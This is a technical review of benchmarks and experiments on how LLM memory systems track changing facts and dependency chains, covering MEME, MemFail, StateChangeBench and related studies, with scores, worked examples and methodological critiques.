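Who maintains the list matters as much as having one. When Qwen2.5-14B had to maintain its own list within 256 tokens, it scored 50% after 256 events. Its final list mentioned the service and resource in question in only 8 of 80 cases, because the model dropped entries it considered inactive. Giving the model the correct state together with the full log also lowered its score, from 85% to 67%.

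Converting 256 events into an explicit state took about 117,000 tokens, or 12,000 with the repeated instructions cached. Reading the state then took about 740 tokens per question, compared with 7,000 for reading the log. Building the state therefore saves tokens overall after about 19 questions, or two with caching.

The logs are also easier to convert than conversation because no event refers to another. Conversation can include a statement like "the freeze is lifted", which makes sense only to someone who knows about the freeze.

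### Why similarity search loses the order

Guo and Guo proved a limit on memory systems that select statements regardless of order, as ordinary BM25 and embedding searches do. Suppose equally ranked sources issue $m$ events about a permission, first a grant and then alternating withdrawals and reconfirmations, and the system selects $b$ of them. Swapping the last two events reverses the correct answer.

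A selection that ignores order returns the same lines for both versions unless it happens to pick one of the two swapped events. There are $(m-1)/2$ withdrawals and as many reconfirmations, and within each group nothing but order marks out the decisive one. The chance of picking either swapped event is therefore at most $2b/(m-1)$. Otherwise, even a perfect reader can only guess and is wrong half the time:

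$$\text{error} \geq \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{2b}{m-1}\right) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{b}{m-1}$$

With two lines selected, the minimum error is 25% for nine events and 47% for 65 events. Sorting the selected lines by date doesn't help, because the decisive lines are missing from the selection. In the experiment, BM25 was wrong 50% of the time at both lengths.

Selecting the newest lines about the permission solves this problem but fails when sources have ranks. If enough lower-ranked events follow the decisive one, they fill the selection and the error is again exactly 50%.

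Mem0's open-source library, which returned the ten memories most similar to the question, scored 46% with Qwen2.5-14B and 55% with phi-4 after 256 events. It retrieved memories from throughout the log without favoring the latest ones.

Retrieval did much better when it selected every line about the service's access to the resource, its group memberships, the groups' grants and the change window, about three lines per question. Replaying just those lines gave the correct answer in all 160 test cases. With these lines, Qwen2.5-14B scored 78% and phi-4 89% at 256 events, about the same as with the explicit state. This search works because its designers wrote the policy's dependencies into it, which is feasible for five fixed rules but much harder when a user adds new rules in passing.

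## Tests of chains in which one rule depends on another

Users sometimes add dependency rules in passing, such as "If I change jobs, use the other calendar." Jung and colleagues' MEME benchmark (ICML 2026) tests whether memory systems apply such rules when the condition later comes true.

### How MEME builds a chain

Jung and colleagues drew two graphs by hand, one of a user's life and one of a software project. Each node is an entity, such as the user's employer or the project's database, and each edge runs from one entity to another that depends on it. The personal graph has 39 entities and 34 edges, and the software graph has 51 entities and 27 edges. Each graph has five roots, which other entities depend on but which don't depend on any entity themselves. The personal roots are the user's home, employer, health condition, relationship status and school.

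For some dependent entities, the user states a replacement rule. In one episode, a user who bikes to work says they will take the subway if they move. For others, the user says only that a dependency exists, for example "this depends on where I live; if I move, this would change". The dependency is always explicit, as in StateMemBench. Many of the values are invented names, which a model can't know from training.

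In each episode one root changes. The gold answers follow from applying the user's rules down the graph. For a chain in which $v_1$ depends on the root $r$, and $v_2$ depends on $v_1$,

$$v_1^* = \phi_{v_1}(r^*), \qquad v_2^* = \phi_{v_2}(v_1^*)$$

where the star marks a value after the change and $\phi$ is the user's rule for that entity. If an entity's parent has changed and the user has given no rule for the new value, the gold answer is "uncertain".

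One episode shows how this works over two hops. The user has tendinitis and has stated these rules, among others:

1. If my health condition changes, my exercise routine becomes yoga twice a week.
2. If my exercise routine changes, I will work out at Crysthene Pool.

Later the user reports that the tendinitis has cleared up, without mentioning exercise or a pool. The question is where they work out now. The health condition is the root, so its change triggers rule 1, which makes the exercise routine yoga twice a week. That change triggers rule 2, which moves the workouts to Crysthene Pool.

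If the user had never stated rule 2 and had said only that their gym depends on their exercise routine, the gold answer would be "uncertain", because the old gym no longer fits and the new one can't be inferred. If rule 1 were missing instead, the new routine would be unknown. The gym would presumably be uncertain too, though the formula doesn't cover that case.

### What the questions ask

MEME has six tasks, two of which concern dependencies.

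| Task | What happens in the history | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Recall | The user states a long value once, such as an error message | The value, word for word |
| Aggregation | The user states related facts in separate sessions | All of the facts |
| Tracking | One entity takes three values in turn | All three, in order |
| Deletion | The user asks the assistant to remove a fact | Any reply that doesn't reveal the fact |
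| Cascade | A parent changes, and a rule gives the new value | The new value alone |
| Absence | A parent changes, and no rule gives a new value | An expression of uncertainty |

Keeping old values helps a system on Tracking, but a Cascade answer fails if it lists the old value beside the new one. A system therefore can't do well on both by always overwriting old values or always reciting them. Deletion is graded so strictly that "I removed your peanut allergy, as you asked" would fail because it reveals the allergy.

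For Cascade, Absence and Deletion, a system gets credit only if it also answered the same question correctly before the change. Without this requirement, a system that had never retrieved the user's gym could answer "I don't know" and pass Absence. On 53 Absence questions, Jung and colleagues found that embedding retrieval had 4 such empty successes without filler, 12 with the usual 32,000 tokens of filler and 27 with 128,000. The requirement doesn't catch a system that had the old value and lost it when the change arrived, which matters for one of the models they tested.

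The benchmark has 100 episodes of about 35,000 tokens each, half from each graph. Four sessions introduce the facts and rules, a fifth session contains the change and the deletion, and unrelated conversations fill the gaps between sessions. After the change, the systems answer 694 questions: 164 on Cascade, 130 on Absence and 100 on each of the other tasks. GPT-4o graded the answers. One of the researchers checked 144 of them and agreed with GPT-4o on 142.

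MEME changes the root only once, so it never tests whether a system can undo the consequences when the root changes back. If the tendinitis came back, the user might reasonably expect their old routine to return.

### Scores in the original test

The six memory systems in this table used gpt-4.1-mini both to maintain their stores and to answer. MD-flat keeps everything in one text file, and Karpathy Wiki compiles daily logs into articles.

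| System | Exact Recall (%) | Aggregation (%) | Tracking (%) | Deletion (%) | Cascade (%) | Absence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-flat | 94 | 45 | 77 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Embedding retrieval | 96 | 33 | 46 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 67 | 35 | 43 | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| BM25 | 100 | 5 | 16 | 27 | 2 | 0 |
| Karpathy Wiki | 11 | 18 | 27 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Graphiti | 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of the six | 62 | 23 | 35 | 17 | 3 | 1 |
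| gpt-4.1-mini, full context | 100 | 27 | 69 | 45 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full context | 50 | 21 | 58 | 39 | 5 | 35 |

Jung and colleagues report unrounded averages of 2.9% on Cascade and 1.4% on Absence, or about five of the 164 Cascade questions and two of the 130 Absence questions. The failure appeared in both graphs, for every root and every type of dependency they examined. Cascade scores were 3% for both one hop and two hops, which is too close to zero to show whether longer chains are harder.

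Graphiti and Karpathy Wiki failed nearly everything, so their results are weak evidence about dependencies. Graphiti scored 3% on Exact Recall because its extraction prompt instructs the model to paraphrase. The results for MD-flat, BM25 and embedding retrieval are more informative, because these systems recalled single facts almost perfectly but failed when one fact depended on another.

Having no memory system didn't help gpt-4.1-mini, which scored 3% on Cascade with the whole history in its context window. Yet the model can follow the rules under easier conditions. When Jung and colleagues supplied only the relevant facts, without filler or dialogue, the scores were much higher:

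| Answering model, relevant facts only | Cascade (%) | Absence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84 | 62 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 74 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60 | 81 |

These ceilings show that the questions are mostly solvable. They also show that part of the Absence task is hard even with perfect retrieval.

The models' limited success on Absence depends largely on the user's explicit warning. Jung and colleagues tested a version of 20 episodes that kept the dependency but removed the warning ("if I move, this would change"). With the relevant facts supplied, removing it lowered Absence scores from 37% to 4% for gpt-4.1-mini and from 59% to 19% for Sonnet 4.6, but barely changed their Cascade scores. Real users seldom add such warnings, so Absence is probably harder in practice than in the main test.

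The prompt may have lowered some models' scores. It instructs the model to give "ONLY the value" and to say if the information isn't in the context. With the full history in its context, Sonnet 4.6 answered only half of the Exact Recall questions correctly, while gpt-4.1-mini answered them all correctly. Weak reasoning is unlikely to explain a failure to copy out an error message. In another experiment, Jung and colleagues saw Sonnet 4 refuse to make inferences because it followed the same instruction strictly, and Sonnet 4.6 may have done the same.

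### Where each system loses the chain

Jung and colleagues traced one software episode through all six systems. The right answer after the change was James Lee. All six systems had stored the change somewhere, but every one gave the old answer, Hyunwoo Nam.

| System | Did the change reach the answering model? | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | No | It ranked below the top five chunks |
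| Graphiti | No | It ranked below the top ten results |
| MD-flat | No | The retrieval step read the file but didn't copy the change out |
| Karpathy Wiki | No | It stayed in a daily log, and the model answered from an article |
| Embedding retrieval | Yes | The model had it and still gave the old answer |
| Mem0 | Yes | The model had it and still gave the old answer |

The misses in the top four rows occur because a question about the user's gym resembles both the statement that names the gym and the rule for replacing it, but has nothing in common with a remark about tendinitis. *MemFail*, by Garg and colleagues, also studies this difficulty, using chains of linked facts. Graphiti's search returned the rule and the old value but not the change. The answering model was right to give the old value, since it saw only those two statements.

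Jung and colleagues also counted failures for BM25 and embedding retrieval on 40 episodes. With five chunks retrieved and Sonnet 4 answering, there were 57 Cascade questions that a system got right before the change and wrong after it. The retrieved text included the rule for all 57 but lacked the change for 32. For the other 25, the model had both the rule and the change.

### Changing the prompt, the search or the answering model

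Jung and colleagues then tried to fix the failures without redesigning the memory systems. In the table, the scores before and after each arrow come from the same episodes.

| Intervention | System | Episodes | Cascade (%) | Absence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized prompts for ingestion and retrieval | MD-flat | 10 | 7 → 2 | 3 → 0 |
| 40 retrieved items instead of 5 | BM25 | 40 | 2 → 2 | 8 → 21 |
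| | Embedding retrieval | 40 | 2 → 0 | 15 → 15 |
| | Mem0 | 40 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 answering | BM25 | 100 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 12 |
| | Embedding retrieval | 100 | 4 → 3 | 0 → 16 |
| | Average of all six | 100 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 6 |
| Answer prompt that spells out the procedure | Embedding retrieval | 20 | 3 → 34 | 0 → 41 |
| | Mem0 | 20 | 0 → 12 | 0 → 37 |
| | BM25 | 20 | 0 → 16 | 0 → 11 |
| | Graphiti | 20 | 3 → 9 | 0 → 11 |
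| | MD-flat | 20 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The prompt optimizer, SIMBA, appended explicit instructions to MD-flat's prompts to record dependency chains and update the facts at the end of them. Over five runs, this raised Tracking from 30% to 92% and Deletion from 2% to 42%, so the model responded to the new instructions. Only the dependency scores did not improve. SIMBA had just ten training episodes, but its instructions were sensible, and a person might well have written similar ones.

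Retrieving more items can bring in a change that ranks too low. Jung and colleagues tried 5, 10, 20 and 40 items, but Cascade scores never rose above 2%. Absence scores improved for the two raw retrieval methods, peaking at 25% for BM25 and 23% for embedding retrieval with 20 items. With 20 or 40 items, most of the remaining Absence failures came from the answering model, while the Cascade failures split roughly evenly between changes that were not retrieved and changes that the model did not use. But that split covers only cases in which the system had been right before the change and then failed, which at a depth of 20 were just 22 of the 128 Cascade cases. Almost none of the 128 succeeded, so in about four out of five the system had already got the earlier question wrong. Jung and colleagues attribute such cases to facts that the system never stored, but BM25 and embedding retrieval store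 the whole text. With those methods, Sonnet 4 must have failed to find or report a plain fact, rather than failed to follow a dependency.

Removing the filler didn't help either. Jung and colleagues tested MD-flat, Mem0 and embedding retrieval with no filler, the usual amount and four times as much, and scores on Cascade and Absence stayed between 0% and 19%. Without filler, each episode has only five short sessions, and embedding retrieval returns five chunks, so Sonnet 4 must have received all the evidence. It still scored near zero on Cascade, although it had scored 60% when given a bare list of the relevant facts. Nothing had been lost in this condition, so the low score can't be explained by Jung and colleagues' correct observation that a capable answering model can't rebuild dependencies that the memory system failed to preserve.

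The intervention that worked best was an answer prompt that tells the model to identify any dependency rules, check whether the source has changed, and then state the current value. As expected from the trace, it helped most where the answering model was already receiving the change. MD-flat stayed at zero because its retrieval step still omitted the change.

Jung and colleagues call this a diagnostic rather than a fix, since the prompt gives the model the method that the benchmark is meant to test. The new prompt also dropped the instruction to give only the value, so the model could reason in writing before it answered. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of this reasoning from the benefit of the method. Applying the prompt to every question also cut Exact Recall from 100% to 55% for BM25 and from 95% to 55% for embedding retrieval.

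### Writing the consequence into the store

In the remaining experiment, Jung and colleagues tried three stronger models as the internal model, which reads each session and maintains the store. They used 20 episodes, with Sonnet 4 answering. These are the results for MD-flat.

| Model maintaining the file | Cascade (%) | Absence (%) | Exact Recall (%) | Tracking (%) | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
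| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 | 7 | 95 | 70 | $0.07 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 11 | 90 | 25 | $0.11 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 30 | 25 | 15 | $0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32 | 59 | 60 | 20 | $4.54 |

Opus 4.7 reached 32% and 59% by working out the effects of a change when the user reported it, rather than when a question was asked later. While reading the early sessions, it wrote each dependency rule on its own line, such as "Contingency: if exercise routine changes, will work out at Crysthene Pool." When the user reported that the tendinitis had cleared up, Opus searched the file for rules that this triggered and wrote that the routine was now yoga twice a week at Crysthene Pool. A later question about the gym closely matches that line, so the retrieval step finds it and the answering model only has to read the value.

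Opus handled missing rules differently. In one software episode, the team moved its project to a new hosting service. Several facts depended on the old service, including a deployment command, and the user hadn't said what would replace them. Opus removed the old values and added a note to ask the user for new ones. When asked for a value, the answering model found none and said it didn't have the information, which counts as correct.

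GPT-5 scored 30% on Absence because it tended to rewrite the file from scratch and discard most of it. In one episode it replaced 32 entries with the four newest, deleting the user's commute. When asked about the commute, the answering model said it didn't have the information. MEME counted this answer as correct because the system had known the commute before the change. MEME's scoring can't distinguish deliberate doubt from lost memory, but GPT-5's 25% on Exact Recall shows that it was losing memories.

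Using the same Opus model barely helped the other two systems. Mem0 reached 3% on Cascade and 0% on Absence at about $6 per episode, and Graphiti reached 0% and 4% at about $37. Jung and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the rules' wording when Mem0 breaks statements into small facts and Graphiti turns them into links between entities. This can't be the full explanation, because in the episode they traced, both systems had kept the rule, even with the weaker gpt-4.1-mini. MD-flat may do better because the model can read the whole file and rewrite any line. Mem0, in the version that Chhikara and colleagues describe, shows the model the stored facts most similar to a new one, and a fact about a gym isn't similar to one about tendinitis.

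MD-flat cost about 70 times as much with Opus as with gpt-4.1-mini, mostly for ingestion. Opus also lost information by reorganizing and paraphrasing its notes as it went, so Exact Recall fell from 95% to 60% and Tracking from 70% to 20%. Replacing a value with its consequence preserves history poorly, but a system that kept the old value with its dates, as Zep's graph is designed to do, could in principle record the consequence without this loss. Code could also do some of the work, as in Fan and colleagues' StateMem method, which checks dependencies deterministically.

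The 32% and 59% scores come from few questions. The subset has about 31 Cascade questions, so 32% means ten right answers, and the true rate could easily be between 20% and 50%. Jung and colleagues later repeated the test three times on the same episodes, using Sonnet 4.6 to answer because Anthropic had retired Sonnet 4. The averages were 38% on Cascade and 40% on Absence. Opus with MD-flat was still the best combination on both tasks, but its Absence score fell 19 points with the new answering model, even though the way of keeping notes stayed the same.

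With Sonnet 4, the scores also fall short of the ceilings of 60% and 81% that it reached when given only the relevant facts. The comparison is inexact because those ceilings come from all 100 episodes. On one subset of 20, gpt-4.1-mini's ceiling for Cascade was 52% instead of 74%, so small subsets can be much harder than the full set, and the real shortfall may be smaller than the measured 28 points.

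### Results with newer answering models

Bao and colleagues ran eight memory systems on all 100 MEME episodes in October 2026. They used GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is newer than any model Jung and colleagues used to answer questions. They also gave three models only the sessions that contained the evidence, in order.

| Cascade / Absence (%) | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
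|---|---|---|---|
| Eight memory systems, lowest to highest | 1–7 / 8–12 | – | 3–9 / 11–20 |
| Full context | 4 / 9 | – | 48 / 24 |
| Evidence sessions only | 2 / 36 | 40 / 94 | 82 / 92 |

The bottom row changes how the original results should be read, because GPT-4o-mini got only 2% of the Cascade questions right even when given every relevant session and no filler. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 82% under the same conditions. A memory system could have helped GPT-4o-mini only by storing the answer itself. Tests that use a small answering model can therefore make a memory system look worse at handling dependencies than it is.

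Testing with a model that cannot follow the chains can also hide how much a memory system loses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which can follow them, scored 9% on Cascade with the best memory system and 48% with the full history. The latter is also higher than the 32% that Opus and MD-flat reached, though on a different set of questions. For histories of this length, giving a capable model the full history appears to be the best published approach to Cascade.

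Bao and colleagues obtained the high Absence scores in the bottom row with an extra instruction, which they added only for those questions. It explained that a fact becomes stale when something it depends on changes, and that the model shouldn't then report the old value. The full-context score of 24% came without this instruction. The instruction must account for some of the difference between 24% and 92%, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

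Bao and colleagues also had a language model check, across the 264 Tracking and Cascade questions, whether each system had retrieved the whole chain or only the value at its end. MemOS returned the needed values for 88% of the questions but the complete chain for only 21%. Mem0 returned the values for 81% and the chain for 39%. RAW-RAG, the plain search over the original text, did best on both, with 91% and 56%. All three systems would look fairly good on a test that checked only the values.

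Retrieving the complete chain didn't always lead to a correct answer. RAW-RAG retrieved it for 56% of the questions, or 149 of 264. Only 100 of the 264 concern Tracking, so at least 49 of those 149 were Cascade questions, yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered just six Cascade questions correctly with RAW-RAG. This is strange for a model that reached 48% with the full history. It may have wrongly answered the question asked before the change, which also loses the credit, but we can't tell from the published scores.

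In a last experiment, Bao and colleagues tested whether the missing material was still in the store. They searched each system's complete store using the gold answers as a guide, then gave GPT-4o-mini the results along with instructions for the type of question. The average score over all six tasks rose from 37% to 57% for MemMachine, a system that keeps the original messages, but only from 28% to 32% for Mem0. Original evidence chosen in the same way gave 62%. So a better search could help MemMachine a great deal, while Mem0's store seems to lack much of what the questions need. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Mem0 because its store was examined as it stood at the end of each episode, when it might already have overwritten facts that earlier questions asked about.

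None of these experiments used the strongest models of December 2026. Scores on the same evidence sessions ranged from 2% to 82% across three models, so the original averages of 3% and 1% are a poor guide to what current assistants can do.

### Longer chains and facts that should survive

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied longer chains in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*. They wrote the 50 cases in their benchmark, StateChangeBench. A system has to identify which stored facts, plans and actions a change affects. The score is F1, which falls when a system misses affected items or flags unaffected ones.

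The test also covers invalidating too much, another problem that MEME leaves out. In an example from the paper, a user is free on Friday afternoon, which makes a review at three o'clock feasible, so the assistant plans to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. The remark doesn't directly contradict the review, but the assistant should reconsider the plan because it depended on the user being free.

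Suppose a user goes to a gym because it is near the office and a friend teaches there. If the user changes jobs, the friend is still a reason to go, so marking the gym as stale would be a mistake. Wang and colleagues' own system, StateGraph, is designed to avoid this by checking, for each link, whether the second fact would still hold if the first were no longer valid. It marks the second fact as stale only if that fact depended strictly on the first and has no other support. If the dependence is weak and nothing else supports the fact, it marks the fact as uncertain. StateGraph's F1 was about 7 points higher than that of CUPMem, the prototype from *STALE*, on one-hop chains and 26 points higher on chains of three or more hops. This suggests that tracking dependencies explicitly matters more as chains grow longer, although 50 cases is a small sample and Wang and colleagues rebuilt CUPMem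 themselves for the comparison.

MEME includes facts unrelated to the change, so a system that forgot everything would fail Exact Recall, but it has none that are connected to the change and still true. In every Absence question, the user has said outright that the old value would change, so treating that value as uncertain is always correct. The benchmark for *PACMI* (2026), a method that passes invalidation along the links between memories, also lacks such facts and has no chains longer than two hops. A system tuned on either benchmark could learn to treat everything downstream of a change as uncertain, and its users would then have to keep confirming things they had never changed.

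## Experiments on what happens when only part of the chain is retrieved

The worked example about business travel had four statements:

1. "For work trips book trains, not flights."
2. "If the client is abroad, flights are fine."
3. "No flights in March, the budget is frozen."
4. "The freeze is lifted."

Together they allow a flight to a foreign client on 28 March. But a memory system may retrieve only some of them, and the answering model usually cannot detect that any are missing.

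### The 16 subsets of the travel example

Suppose the answering model makes no mistakes and applies exactly the statements it receives. Four statements have 16 possible subsets, counting the empty one.

| Answer that the retrieved statements support | Subsets | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (right) | 2; 1+2; 2+4; 1+2+4; 2+3+4; 1+2+3+4 | 6 |
| No (wrong) | 1; 3; 1+3; 1+4; 2+3; 1+2+3; 1+3+4 | 7 |
| No applicable rule | none; 4; 3+4 | 3 |

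The answer is right whenever the subset includes statement 2 and either omits statement 3 or also includes statement 4. Retrieving more statements can therefore make a correct answer wrong. With statements 1 and 2, the model correctly answers yes. Adding statement 3 changes the answer to no, and adding statement 4 changes it back.

If the system finds each statement independently with probability $p$, then

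$$P(\text{full chain}) = p^4, \qquad P(\text{right}) = p\,\bigl(1 - p(1-p)\bigr).$$

For $p = 0.8$, the system finds the full chain 41% of the time but gives the right answer 67% of the time, so about four in ten right answers come from an incomplete chain. The answer is wrong 29% of the time, and no rule applies in the remaining 3%. The probability of a right answer still rises with $p$, so better retrieval helps on average, even though retrieving one extra statement can hurt.

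The score depends on which question is asked about the four statements. If the question is about a client in the user's own country, the correct answer is no, and no subset of the statements supports a yes. The same system would be right 83% of the time on this question, sometimes because it had found the March ban but not its cancellation. Requiring correct answers to both questions lowers the score to 54%, which is closer to the rate at which the system finds the whole chain.

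These percentages hold only if the system finds every statement equally often and independently of the others, which is unrealistic here. Statement 4 shares no distinctive word with the question, so a search is more likely to miss it than the other three. If the system finds the first three with probability 0.9 and the fourth with probability 0.3, the answer is right 33% of the time and wrong 66% of the time. A store that always returned a ban together with its cancellation would do much better. With $p = 0.8$ for statement 2, it would be right 80% of the time.

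Equal probabilities are more plausible for an old statement and its direct replacement. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) tested six embedding models on such pairs, and they ranked the current fact above the stale one in 45.7% to 55.7% of cases, which is close to chance.

### Scoring the evidence as well as the answer

Scoring retrieval separately is one way to detect lucky answers. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) distinguishes Evidence Recall, the share of the annotated evidence that a system retrieves, from Complete Evidence Recall, which gives credit only when the system retrieves all of that evidence. In the travel example with $p = 0.8$, the system would score 80% on Evidence Recall and 41% on Complete Evidence Recall, and 67% of its answers would be right.

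Evidence Recall can also be misleading in individual cases. Retrieving statements 1, 2 and 3 gives a recall of three quarters but leads to the wrong answer, while retrieving only statement 2 gives a recall of one quarter and leads to the right one.

Complete Evidence Recall, by contrast, can be too strict. A system might work out during ingestion that statement 4 cancels statement 3, and keep only statements 1 and 2. It would have the right rule in force but get no credit. The annotations can also be wrong. *Causal Memory Policy* examined 51 LongMemEval questions that need several pieces of evidence and found eight whose gold answers don't follow from the annotated evidence. In one of them, the annotated amounts add up to $850, but the gold answer is $5,850.

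Real answers show a similar gap between evidence and accuracy. *Where Did the Evidence Go?* (2026) had a model judge the answers to 108 multi-hop questions. The judge accepted 89.5% at least in part when the answering model had all the annotated evidence, and 71.4% when it didn't. These rates work out to 34 of 38 and 50 of 70, so most of the 84 accepted answers came from incomplete evidence. The 84 include 35 correct refusals to answer, some of which needed less evidence. But even if all 35 refusals came from incomplete evidence, the judge would still have accepted 15 other answers in that group.

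Checking the evidence only behind wrong answers misses all such cases. *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (2026) uses GPT-5 mini to label the evidence behind wrong answers as complete, partial or absent, and assumes complete evidence behind every right one. If $a$ is the accuracy and $r$ the share of wrong answers with complete evidence, its estimate of overall completeness is

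$$\hat{c} = a + (1-a)\,r.$$

In the travel example, $r$ is zero because a perfect reader always answers correctly when given all four statements. The formula therefore gives 67%, but the true figure is 41%. The paper acknowledges that its assumption can overestimate completeness. The error should be largest for questions like this one, which a reader can answer correctly from many incomplete subsets of the statements.

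### How MemFail assigns blame

Garg and colleagues check each fact at every stage, whether or not the final answer is right. In MemFail, a judge (GPT-5-mini) asks up to four questions about each fact that an answer needs:

1. Is the fact anywhere in the complete store? If not, it is a storage failure.
2. Does the stored version preserve the details that matter? If not, it is a summary failure.
3. Did the fact reach the answering model? If not, it is a retrieval failure.
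4. Did the model use the facts correctly? If not, it is a reasoning failure.

The order matters because a fact that was never stored can't be retrieved, and each error is attributed to the earliest failure. This is a simplification. *EdgeMem* (2026) traced 27 failures from the original conversation to the answer and found that several things had often gone wrong in the same case, since each stage treats the previous stage's output as true.

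People labelled 364 of the cases the MemFail judge had classified and agreed with it on 358. However, neither the judge nor the people found any reasoning failures in that sample, so the comparison doesn't show how reliable the judge's reasoning failure label is.

One of MemFail's published examples gives some reason to doubt its scoring. Marek gives a carved wooden coin only to people he has been friends with for at least seven years, and a friend of eight years asks whether he will get one. The model replied, "Probably — but not guaranteed." MemFail counts this as a reasoning failure because its gold answer is yes. But the rule only excludes people who have been friends with Marek for less than seven years and doesn't guarantee a coin to everyone else, so the model's answer seems better than the gold answer.

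### Chains that lose their later links

MemFail's Long-Hop test has 92 chains, of which 31 have one hop, 32 have two and 29 have three. A chain with three hops consists of four facts. The facts never change, so the test separates collecting a chain from handling overrides. The software puts each fact of a chain in a different conversation. The question names the start of the chain and asks about its end, without mentioning anything in between. The model chooses from five options.

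In one case, Carlos adores rainy afternoons, rainy afternoons lead him to bake banana bread, and banana bread makes him post cheerful photos. The question is what he does on the kind of afternoon he adores. The memory system retrieved the first fact and an unrelated one about a woman who wears bright scarves on foggy mornings. It missed the facts about banana bread and photos, and the model answered that Carlos would back up his files.

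Qiu's *Bridge Starvation* is named after the same failure. The intermediate items, or bridges, don't appear in the question, so a system that searches only once never looks for them. In the travel example, the bridge is the budget freeze. Qiu reproduced the failure with chains of two to five hops in histories of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. It did not occur on the short texts of MuSiQue, a multi-hop question set, presumably because one search through a short text can return most of it.

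Garg and colleagues tested four memory systems on Long-Hop, and a baseline, Verbatim-RAG, which stores whole conversations and searches them with embeddings. StructMem, which organizes memories as a graph, did well. Long-Hop was among the weakest tasks for Verbatim-RAG, because nothing in its store links facts from separate conversations. A-Mem's long descriptive notes used many more tokens than the other memory systems' entries but did not improve results on tasks that depend on retrieval. Mem0 did comparatively badly on most of the benchmark but well on Coexisting-Facts, a task that requires several compatible preferences at once. StructMem failed badly on that task, so a good result on chains doesn't mean a system retrieves well in general.

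A system can answer a Long-Hop question correctly without finding the whole chain. Random guessing succeeds one time in five. A system that retrieved only the last fact about Carlos would probably also pass, because posting photos is the only one of the five options that this fact mentions. The separate check on each fact is therefore more informative than accuracy.

Retrieving more items generally improved accuracy little in MemFail, as in MEME's depth sweep. Coexisting-Facts was the exception, because a larger selection is likely to include more of the user's preferences. Reasoning failures were rare on nearly every task, with either 5 or 20 items. In MEME, by contrast, models often had both the rule and the change and still answered wrongly. This is probably because a complete chain of compatible facts is easy to follow, whereas a model given a superseded statement and its replacement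 has to choose between them.

Garg and colleagues also varied the internal model, using GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Gemini 3.1 model. They found no general improvement from stronger models and concluded that architecture limits these systems more than intelligence does. That may be true of the four systems they tested, but it is too broad a claim for memory systems in general. Dependency scores rose substantially when Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the model maintaining MEME's plain text file.

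### Rules that lose their condition

MemFail's Conditional-Facts test checks whether a rule's condition is preserved through ingestion and retrieval. It covers 32 kinds of condition, including times of day, moods, noise levels and who is present. In one case, a man named Thorne starts building clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The retrieved memories included the facts that he builds them and that he keeps a motivation chart on the wall, but not the threshold. When the question put his motivation at 5 out of 10, the model could only guess that he probably wouldn't begin a full new build.

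In another case, retrieval caused the loss. Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The store contained enough information to recover this condition, but the retrieved version gave it only as "certain visits to places". The model therefore predicted that she might write one from a distant resort.

The test has two versions. In the easy one, a single sentence in a short essay states both the behaviour and the condition. The hard one splits them between two sentences and uses a third to connect them, with other material in between. All four memory systems lost or altered critical details in the hard version.

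Part of this result comes from how Garg and colleagues generated the hard essays. They told the model writing them not to use "only when", "if", "unless" and similar expressions, and to use softer links such as "most of the time it happens". The gold answer still follows the original strict rule. A memory system that records "usually" may therefore represent the essay accurately but be marked wrong for weakening a strict rule that wasn't in it. This doesn't apply to a lost number like Thorne's, but it makes the hard version a poor measure of how often systems damage explicit instructions.

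Verbatim-RAG stores everything, so it can't lose a condition during summarization, and Conditional-Facts was its best task. But storing everything hurts its performance on chains, as its Long-Hop results show. Failing to retrieve a stored fact is less serious than losing it during summarization. *EdgeMem* found a case in which A-Mem had kept all the relevant facts but retrieved only some of them, so its answer missed two of three items. A better search could fix that, but it couldn't help in another case, where a system called CAM had dropped the key fact while summarizing.

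### When the obsolete statement comes back too

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, from October 2026, studies a different failure, in which the answering model has the newest statement but still answers from the old one. The experiments use the single-hop questions from FactConsolidation. On the 6K list, 74 of the 100 questions concern an item with an older, conflicting statement, and the other 26 concern an item with only one statement.

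In the first experiment, BM25 ranked individual statements and added them until it reached a limit of 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens. The software then restored the selected statements to their original order, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, answered the questions.

| Evidence supplied | Statements, on average | All questions (%) | With an older statement (%) | Without one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
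| 64 tokens | 4 | 45 | 26 | 100 |
| 128 tokens | 9 | 40 | 20 | 96 |
| 256 tokens | 17 | 36 | 16 | 92 |
| 512 tokens | 34 | 32 | 12 | 88 |
| Whole list | 455 | 37 | 15 | 100 |
| Nothing | 0 | 19 | 0 | 73 |

The newest statement was in the evidence for all 100 questions at every limit, so losing it can't explain the drop in accuracy from 45% to 32%. The old statement was also there whenever a question had one. The larger limits therefore added only other material, which made an already difficult choice harder. Between the smallest and largest limits, the model lost 14 correct answers and gained one. In ten of the 14 it switched to the real-world fact, and in the other four it answered "UNKNOWN".

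The whole list scored 37%, above the 32% for 512 tokens, which suggests that more evidence is not always worse. BM25 selects statements that resemble the question, and these may distract a model more than the varied contents of the full list.

A second experiment isolated the effect of the obsolete statement. For each of the 74 questions with a conflict, the model received four statements. In one condition, it received the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the obsolete statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. Both conditions used the same prompt, which included the benchmark's rules about numbering and real-world facts.

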